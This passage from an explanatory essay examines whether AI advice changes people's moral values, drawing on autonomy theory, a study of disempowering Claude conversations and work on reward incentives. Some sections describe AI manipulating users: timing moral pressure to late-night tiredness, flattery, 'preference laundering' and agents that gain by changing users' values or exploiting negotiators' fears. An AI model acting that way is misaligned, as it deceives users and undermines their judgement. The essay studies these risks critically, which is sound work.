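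The researchers measured whether a conversation could lead someone astray, but they usually could not tell whether it had. They also don't treat all deference as harmful. A high rating might mean that the advice was useful, or only that the person was relieved not to have to decide.

One advantage an AI has over Eleanor's friend is that it will explain its advice for as long as the user likes. If the lawyer asks why she should apologise, is told that money doesn't replace the evenings her brother has given up, and sees that this is true, she no longer depends on the AI's word. She could check her understanding as Hills suggests, by applying the reason to another case, such as a colleague who always covers for her at work.

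### When everyone asks the same models

A widely used model that gives bad advice can mislead millions of people in the same direction, while a friend would mislead only a few. Even good advice from a model might make people's views more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI-generated ideas helped people write better stories but made the stories more similar to one another. The same may not be true of moral judgements, although they, like stories, often begin with a suggestion.

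In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the effect could reinforce itself. Models learn from what people write, people adopt some of what the models tell them, and later models learn from what those people write. Society could then settle on a view, possibly a false one, and stop encountering reasons to change it.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Five people rate how much adult children owe their parents, from 0 to 10, and answer 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. A model trained on their answers gives the average, 5. Each person then moves a fifth of the way towards the model:

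new view = 0.8 × old view + 0.2 × model's view

The gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks by a fifth with each round of retraining and advice. After five rounds, it has fallen from 6 points to about 2, although nobody has learned anything about parents or children. If the company had instead tuned the model to always answer 7, the group's average would have risen from 5 to about 6.3.

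The loop also makes weak evidence look strong. After five rounds, the lawyer might find that the AI, her colleagues and her neighbours all roughly agree. She could take this as independent confirmation, when the same model had influenced all of them.

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with simulations and with records of ChatGPT conversations. They found that the diversity of ideas in the conversations dropped suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or suit different tasks. A drop in the diversity of ideas people discuss with a chatbot also doesn't show that their values have become more alike.

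People who learn the same relevant facts may come to agree, so convergence isn't always a bad sign. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot brought people's choices closer together and made them more accurate where accuracy could be measured. But if the shared view is wrong, a society needs people who still hold a different view and can argue for it.

### What AI could improve

The same abilities that make AI persuasive could help people reason better. A model that can find 37 claims for one side can also find the best few for each side, even for someone who has no well-informed friend to ask. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that even an AI that leans towards its user can improve some decisions by mentioning things the user had overlooked.

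An AI could also check whether the lawyer's judgements are consistent. Last month she told a colleague that sending money was no substitute for visiting his mother, and she now says that it is a substitute in her own case. With a record of both statements, the AI could ask what makes the cases different. Her colleague lived ten minutes from his mother, which may justify the difference. If nothing justifies it, she has found an error by her own standards, and correcting it is the kind of change that Taylor counts as a gain.

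In a personal conflict, an AI might help most by stating the other side fairly. It could describe the quarrel as her brother might see it, say which parts it was guessing, and suggest that she ask him. This would counter the neglect of the other person that Cheng and colleagues found in flattering replies. It would also leave the judgement to her, so she would have less reason to defer to it.

But designers can't assume that a model will do this just because they told it to. The career agent, for example, almost never challenged anyone. People may also prefer an AI that doesn't challenge them. Cheng and colleagues found that users liked the approving AI better than the disapproving one, although Conlon and Schwardmann found that users enjoyed extra flattery less than the ordinary amount. Users might therefore accept an AI that disagrees politely and gives its reasons, even if they dislike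 one that condemns them.

### How to test for better-founded judgements

Most of these experiments measured how far people moved or how certain they felt. To find out whether their judgements became better founded, researchers would have to test whether people moved for good reasons and resisted bad ones. They could randomly give participants either sound arguments or arguments with a planted flaw, such as a false statistic or a conclusion that doesn't follow, and compare the results:

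discernment = shift after sound arguments − shift after flawed arguments

Suppose an AI's sound arguments shift people's views by 10 points and its flawed ones shift them by 9. The AI is persuasive, but its users barely distinguish good reasons from bad. If the figures were 6 and 1, the AI would be less persuasive, but its users would be judging its arguments much better. To test this, researchers would need to choose flaws that people on both sides of the moral question can recognise, and explain those flaws to participants before they left.

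A test of whether AI improves people's value judgements should include some people who reflect without help and others who read the same arguments on paper. Without these groups, researchers could not tell whether the AI improved anyone's judgement or only changed it. They could also vary which side the AI presents first. Once participants have read both sides, their conclusions should depend very little on the order.

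Some measures would apply directly to the lawyer. Researchers could ask her to state her brother's case, then ask him whether she had got it right. They could describe the quarrel again in different words to see whether her answer changed. A few months later, they could ask her why she had apologised or refused to, and whether she would give a friend in the same position the same advice.

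## Are values revised with an AI's help still a person's own?

Suppose the lawyer would pass all those tests. She has talked to an AI most evenings for six months. She used to put her career first, but now she puts her father first and has turned down the partnership. She can state the case against her decision, and her answer stays the same however someone words the question. Her brother is pleased but uneasy, and says it sounds like the chatbot talking.

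He could be right even if her reasons are good. The AI influenced which memories she dwelt on and which facts she heard, and different ones might have led her to an equally well-reasoned decision to move. Philosophers discuss this as a question of autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own values.

### What makes a value one's own

In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt points out that people have desires about their own desires. One addict craves a drug and wishes he didn't, while another is glad to crave it. Frankfurt thinks the first addict's craving moves him against his will, because he doesn't endorse it. The lawyer wants to spend her evenings with her father, and she wants to want this, so by Frankfurt's test the desire is hers. She would fail the test if she spent them with him out of guilt she wished she didn't feel.

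But six months of conversation could have produced her endorsement as well as her desire. Frankfurt thought that once a person fully identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter how she came to do so. This is hard to accept in the case of a cult recruit, who may endorse his new values wholeheartedly.

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) and later work, John Christman therefore takes a person's history into account. He argues that a value is someone's own only if she would not reject it, or feel alienated from it, on learning how she came to hold it. She must be able to reflect on that process without the influences that shaped the value also distorting her reflection. She need not have approved of the process at the time, or even noticed it.

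The lawyer could try this by rereading the conversations. She might find that the AI asked what she and her father used to do together, explained how Parkinson's disease progresses, and twice raised the case for moving. She would probably still feel her decision was hers. Or she might learn that the company had tuned the AI to keep people talking in the evenings, and that the AI had changed the subject whenever she mentioned the new job. She might then feel used, although every fact it gave her was true.

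The difficulty is that the messages have already helped to shape the person who rereads them. Christman's requirement that reflection be undistorted addresses this only if someone can recognise distortion without first knowing which values are really hers. Spending several weeks away from the AI before rereading the messages might help, but it would not undo the ways she has changed since the spring.

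Supporters of relational accounts doubt that anyone forms values alone. People learn what to care about from parents, friends and teachers, so depending on others is normal and often makes autonomy possible. For Andrea Westlund, an autonomous person is ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. Marina Oshana places more conditions on the person's circumstances, including that nobody else has effective control over how she lives.

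On these accounts, the lawyer's reliance on an AI is not suspect in itself. How she responds when her brother challenges her matters more. She answers for her own view if she replies from what she has come to understand, but not if she opens the app to find out what she thinks. Oshana would also ask whether the lawyer still sees people who disagree with the AI, and whether she could stop using it. The lawyer could meet both Frankfurt's and Christman's conditions and still have nobody but the AI left to talk to, which a relational account would count as a loss of autonomy.

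### Persuasion and manipulation

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a way to judge the influence itself. Persuading someone means openly giving her reasons and leaving her to weigh them. Coercing her means removing her acceptable alternatives. Manipulating her means covertly exploiting weaknesses in how she makes decisions, so that she acts for reasons she doesn't recognise.

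An AI that tells the lawyer how her father's illness is likely to progress is persuading her, even if the news upsets her. But if it has learned that she gives way when tired, and so brings up her duty to her father only late at night, it is exploiting a weakness she may not notice.

Critics reply that manipulation can be visible, as when a relative says "after all I've done for you." Susser and colleagues also treat manipulation as intentional, so their account is hard to apply to an AI that picked up a habit in training that nobody planned. Michael Klenk proposes instead that manipulators are careless about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. This fits AI better, since a system trained only to get a result may use whichever method works. The company that trains it could be careless in Klenk's sense without intending to manipulate anyone.

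Knowing a person's values makes it easier to persuade or manipulate them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for AI that adapts to individuals, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system could slowly shift what a user wants towards something commercially useful, then appear to be serving the user's wishes. If the lawyer's AI had done this, her satisfaction with it would be poor evidence that it had respected her.

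### Measuring the loss of one's own judgement

Sharma and colleagues designed their study of conversations with Claude to measure such problems. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest:

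- **Reality distortion:** an AI leads him to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- **Value judgement distortion:** he knows the facts and thinks the forest matters, but the conversation presses him, without his noticing, into putting economic needs first.
- **Action distortion:** he still values the forest but asks the AI to write his public comment, and it misstates his position.

A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, who depends on the doctor for both information and treatment. That dependence creates a potential for harm, but a good doctor doesn't harm the patient. For values, the potential arises when users delegate moral judgements to the AI. It is mild if someone occasionally asks for the AI's opinion, moderate if she regularly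 uses the AI as an arbiter of right and wrong, and severe if she systematically hands moral judgement over to the AI.

The study used 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated how severe each kind of potential was. These approximate rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

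| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development. Rates were also higher when users were vulnerable, attached to the AI, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

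Users mostly asked for the judgements they received, such as whether they were wrong or what to say to a partner, and seldom objected to the answers. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgement and that Claude went along with it. This isn't manipulation as usually understood, but it could still leave someone with values she has never examined.

The researchers also looked for signs that potential distortion had become actual, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some people sent messages the AI had written for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". By their own account, they felt alienated from what they had done, much as Christman describes. But most people who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret.

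The study found no case of actual value judgement distortion, but this is weak reassurance. The method depends on users recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation, and a person whose values an AI had thoroughly displaced would be among the least likely to do so.

### How far to trust the figures

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 labels. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of the labels exactly and came within one level of 96%. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would do so for every label except "severe".

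Small errors also matter a great deal when a problem is rare. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone could account for nearly the whole rate of severe value judgement distortion. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out an error of that size. The filter may also have made the measured rates too low, because it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on some scale. Sharma and colleagues present the results as a broad picture, not as precise estimates.

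The study rated each conversation separately, so it could not have detected a change like the lawyer's. Each evening's conversation might be rated "none" or "mild" while her values shifted considerably over six months. The study also covered only Claude and did not compare its users with people who took the same questions to friends.

Read literally, the definition of disempowerment in Anthropic's summary is also too broad. It covers people whose value judgements "shift away from those they actually hold", which would include anyone who successfully revises a value. The paper instead refers to judgements that are inauthentic to a person's values. This avoids the problem but leaves open whether the lawyer's old or new values are the authentic ones.

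To look for trends, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics cannot fully explain the increase. The increase may reflect new models released at about that time, a change in who gave ratings, or a greater willingness among users to discuss personal troubles, but the researchers could not separate these explanations.

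Users generally rated potentially disempowering conversations favourably. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed favourable when users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were also low for actual value judgement distortion, though that result deserves little weight because the researchers had found no confirmed example to check the classifier against.

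Companies use such preferences to train AI, often through a preference model, which predicts the replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited an AI to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to select among them. This selection barely changed the rate of disempowering replies, so training an AI with this model would not have strongly encouraged such replies, but would not have eliminated them either.

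### Why an AI may gain by changing people

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that what satisfies people stays the same, which makes it simplest to train an AI to satisfy them. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and *R*_θ for the score she would give the AI's actions in that state. Because the AI's actions can change θ, the designers have to decide which θ to use when scoring those actions.

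Suppose the lawyer's AI can either leave her values alone or shift them. Leaving them alone scores 6 a month. Shifting them scores 2 a month by her old values and 9 by her new ones, which she holds from the second month on. The table shows the total scores over three months.

| Which values do the scoring | Leave her values alone | Shift her values | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she starts with | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Leave them alone |
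| Those she holds each month | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 | Shift them |
| Those she ends with | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 | Shift them |

The lawyer and the AI are the same in every row, and only the choice of judge differs. The result also depends on the length of time. Over two months, the second rule would favour leaving her values alone by 12 to 11, and the incentive to change them appears only in the third month.

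In a starker example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which he scores each later one at +100. An AI that maximises the total of the scores he gives at each interaction will convert him if it expects more than two interactions. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to this rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

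Scoring everything by a person's initial values is a flawed remedy because it can entrench those values. In another of their examples, Charlie begins with unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorses. A therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Scoring by initial values would be a particularly bad rule for helping people revise their values, because every revision would be scored by the values being revised.

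We can't tell from the scores alone which rule is right. If the lawyer had instead come to love classical music, like Callard's student, the same scores could describe a good education. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They find that each either encourages some undesirable influence or is so cautious that it would have the AI do nothing in many settings. They remain hopeful because people often help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

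*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that designers need to know why a person's answers changed. An AI should give the later answers more weight if they express a better-formed view, but should not adjust to them if they vary at random. Either kind of change could produce the same sequence of answers.

Chatbot companies typically train on preferences from single interactions, so the incentive to change someone over months is probably less direct than for a recommender system. But ratings from single interactions can miss how preferences change. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that relationship-seeking AI is most appealing at first, and that users grow to like more functional versions over time. A company that trained on the lawyer's rating from the first evening could therefore build something she would not have chosen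 after six months.

### Changing values to reach an agreement

The same incentive could arise in negotiation. Osman and d'Inverno suggest that people or software agents might persuade others to change their value systems, either by introducing new values or by changing how much existing ones count. They point out that in traditional negotiation, the parties look for terms that suit their existing values. If those values changed, the parties might accept solutions they would otherwise have rejected.

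Suppose the older members of the mutual-help community want three visits a week, and the volunteers can manage one. An agent acting for the volunteers could look for better terms, such as one visit and several phone calls. Or it could try to get the older members to value independence more, so they ask for less.

The second approach can be ordinary argument. The agent might tell the members openly that it hopes to change their minds, and explain that people who do some of their own shopping tend to stay mobile for longer. If this is true, it gives the members a reason to value independence whether or not the negotiation succeeds. They can dispute the claim, and ask the volunteers to reconsider their values in return.

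The agent is no longer engaging in ordinary argument if it tells each lonely member privately that the others find her a burden. That exploits her fear of rejection and keeps her from checking the claim with her neighbours. Persuasion is also suspect if the only reason offered for a change is that it would produce a deal. "We could settle this today if you cared less about company" may be a reason to accept a compromise, but it doesn't show that company matters less than she thought. And if she depends on the volunteers for food, fear of annoying them may lead her to agree that independence is important.

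Rewarding AI agents for reaching agreements raises the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe. An agent may find it easier to change the values of the most pliable members than to find terms that suit everyone, and the people who move furthest may be those with the least confidence. A simple protection would be to reward agents only for agreements that members would accept by the values they held when the talks began. That would remove the incentive to change members' values, but it would also give agents no credit for an honest argument that changed someone's mind. A community might prefer to let agents propose changes of values openly and leave the members to discuss them.

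Osman and d'Inverno also describe what can happen if nobody is persuaded. A member may leave for a group that suits her better, or stay and recognise the group's values without adopting them. She may also revise her own values later, after living with the group's rules. These options matter for autonomy because a member who can leave or disagree is under less pressure to be persuaded. If software negotiates in her absence, it can make concessions for her but can't revise her values.

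### Losing the skill of judging

Even if each of the lawyer's decisions is her own, she may become worse at making them. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), Shannon Vallor argues that moral judgement is partly a skill, which people acquire by practice and can lose without it. A machine that takes over this practice might therefore weaken their character even if it gives good answers. Care is one of her examples. Someone who looks after a sick parent learns patience and attention by having to exercise them, and may not learn them if a robot does the work.

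People can lose a skill without losing autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, but can still go where they want. They count deskilling as disempowering only if people need the lost skill to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those judgements. Noticing that a brother is exhausted seems to be such a skill. If the lawyer leaves this to an AI, she may stop noticing things that she never types into it.

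Vallor also expects that technology could improve moral skills if people designed it to, as Lara and Deckers propose to do with their Socratic assistant. The debaters who practised against an AI became more persuasive when they later argued without it, which suggests that people can build a skill with a machine's help. But persuading others is a different skill from judging well, and the debaters eventually had to argue on their own, whereas the lawyer can return to her AI whenever a decision is hard.

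Whether AI support builds a person's skill or replaces it probably depends on who does the difficult part. The lawyer gets practice if the AI asks her what her brother might be feeling and comments on her answer, but not if it writes her apology. Researchers could test this by giving people a moral problem to work through without the AI after several months, and comparing their responses with how they handled a similar problem at the start. They would also need a group that didn't use AI, because people may grow wiser with time.

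### Safeguards

The most direct answer to hidden influence is for the company to tell the lawyer what it trained the AI to achieve and whether it earns more the longer she talks to the AI. She needs this information to apply Christman's test, but it may not protect her from the influence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about its bias.

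If a person kept a dated record of what she valued, what changed and why, she would be able to see a slow shift that no single conversation reveals. But the record would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate her, so she should control it and be able to delete it. She should also write the reasons herself, because an AI may give a tidier and more flattering account than what happened.

Waiting makes sense before a step that is hard to reverse, such as refusing the partnership. Much of the persuasive effect of a single conversation about policy fades within months. But in the 2026 experiment on moral values, brief conversations with a persuasive chatbot led to shifts that persisted, so a value that survives a delay isn't necessarily her own. The delay is also a weak test if she keeps talking to the same AI every evening.

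Hearing opposing views would help her notice what the AI has left out. A second AI, ideally from a different company, could argue the other side, since two copies of the same model may omit the same things. It would have to argue seriously, because an AI that raises one weak objection and then agrees with her could make her more confident without testing her view.

Friends and relatives can compare the lawyer with the person they have known for years, which an AI cannot easily do. But they have their own interests. Her brother will have less to do if she stays, so he is not a neutral judge of her decision. Some of the people who most need company also have the least, so advising them to talk to a friend would not be enough. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the conversations in which users relied heavily on Claude came from people whose other support had collapsed.

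*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting an AI's influence on a person's preferences. Designers would compare how the preferences develop with the AI to how they would have developed under some baseline, and cap both the total difference and how fast it grows. Suppose the lawyer rates the importance of her father's care at 4 out of 10. She would have raised it to 5 without the AI, but raises it to 8 with the AI's help. Her rating rises by 4 points, of which 3 count as the AI's influence.

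Nobody can observe what the lawyer would have thought without the AI, so designers would have to estimate it, perhaps from similar people. The right baseline depends on the purpose, and the proposal's baseline for education is a human tutor rather than no help. A cap could catch gradual steering that safeguards on single replies miss. But it limits good and bad influence alike, and would restrain an AI that helped someone like Taylor's Pete recognise a false assumption in one afternoon. It might work better as a warning that prompts the lawyer to review the record than as a fixed limit.

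### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and care about their long-term wellbeing. Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. If it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a warning sign. It should encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, so it need not teach someone to program if she only wants the code.

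The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise starts from people's right to pursue their own goals. It forbids the assistant from steering users to serve its own agenda, and notes that selective emphasis and omitting relevant facts can be ways of steering. By default, the assistant should take an objective point of view and present the main perspectives on disputed questions. It should also not flatter users, and should support their ties with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

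The two companies agree on much of this but differ in emphasis. OpenAI's rule against agendas addresses the hidden influence that Susser and colleagues describe. Anthropic's test for reliance is closer to Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts because it depends on what the person would endorse. That test can accommodate a user who wants to depend on the AI for some things, but Claude has to predict her considered view and may get it wrong. OpenAI's rule is easier to state, although an assistant still has to decide which facts are relevant and which perspectives to include.

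Both approaches respond to something people ask for. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents objected to AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. But the lawyer may sincerely ask for a verdict, and a model that always returned the question to her would override that choice while trying to protect her autonomy. It could instead give its view, its reasons and the strongest objection, then ask what she thinks. This would be compatible with both documents.

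Neither document limits how far a user's values may shift over months or requires a record of those shifts that the user can inspect. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and could miss long-term patterns. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users periodically and that companies could train on long-term outcomes. Their data come from the month before Anthropic published its constitution, so the study can't show whether the new rules changed Claude's behaviour. To find out, researchers could repeat the study and follow consenting users for a year, asking them at intervals what they value, why, and how they feel about the conversations that shaped those values.
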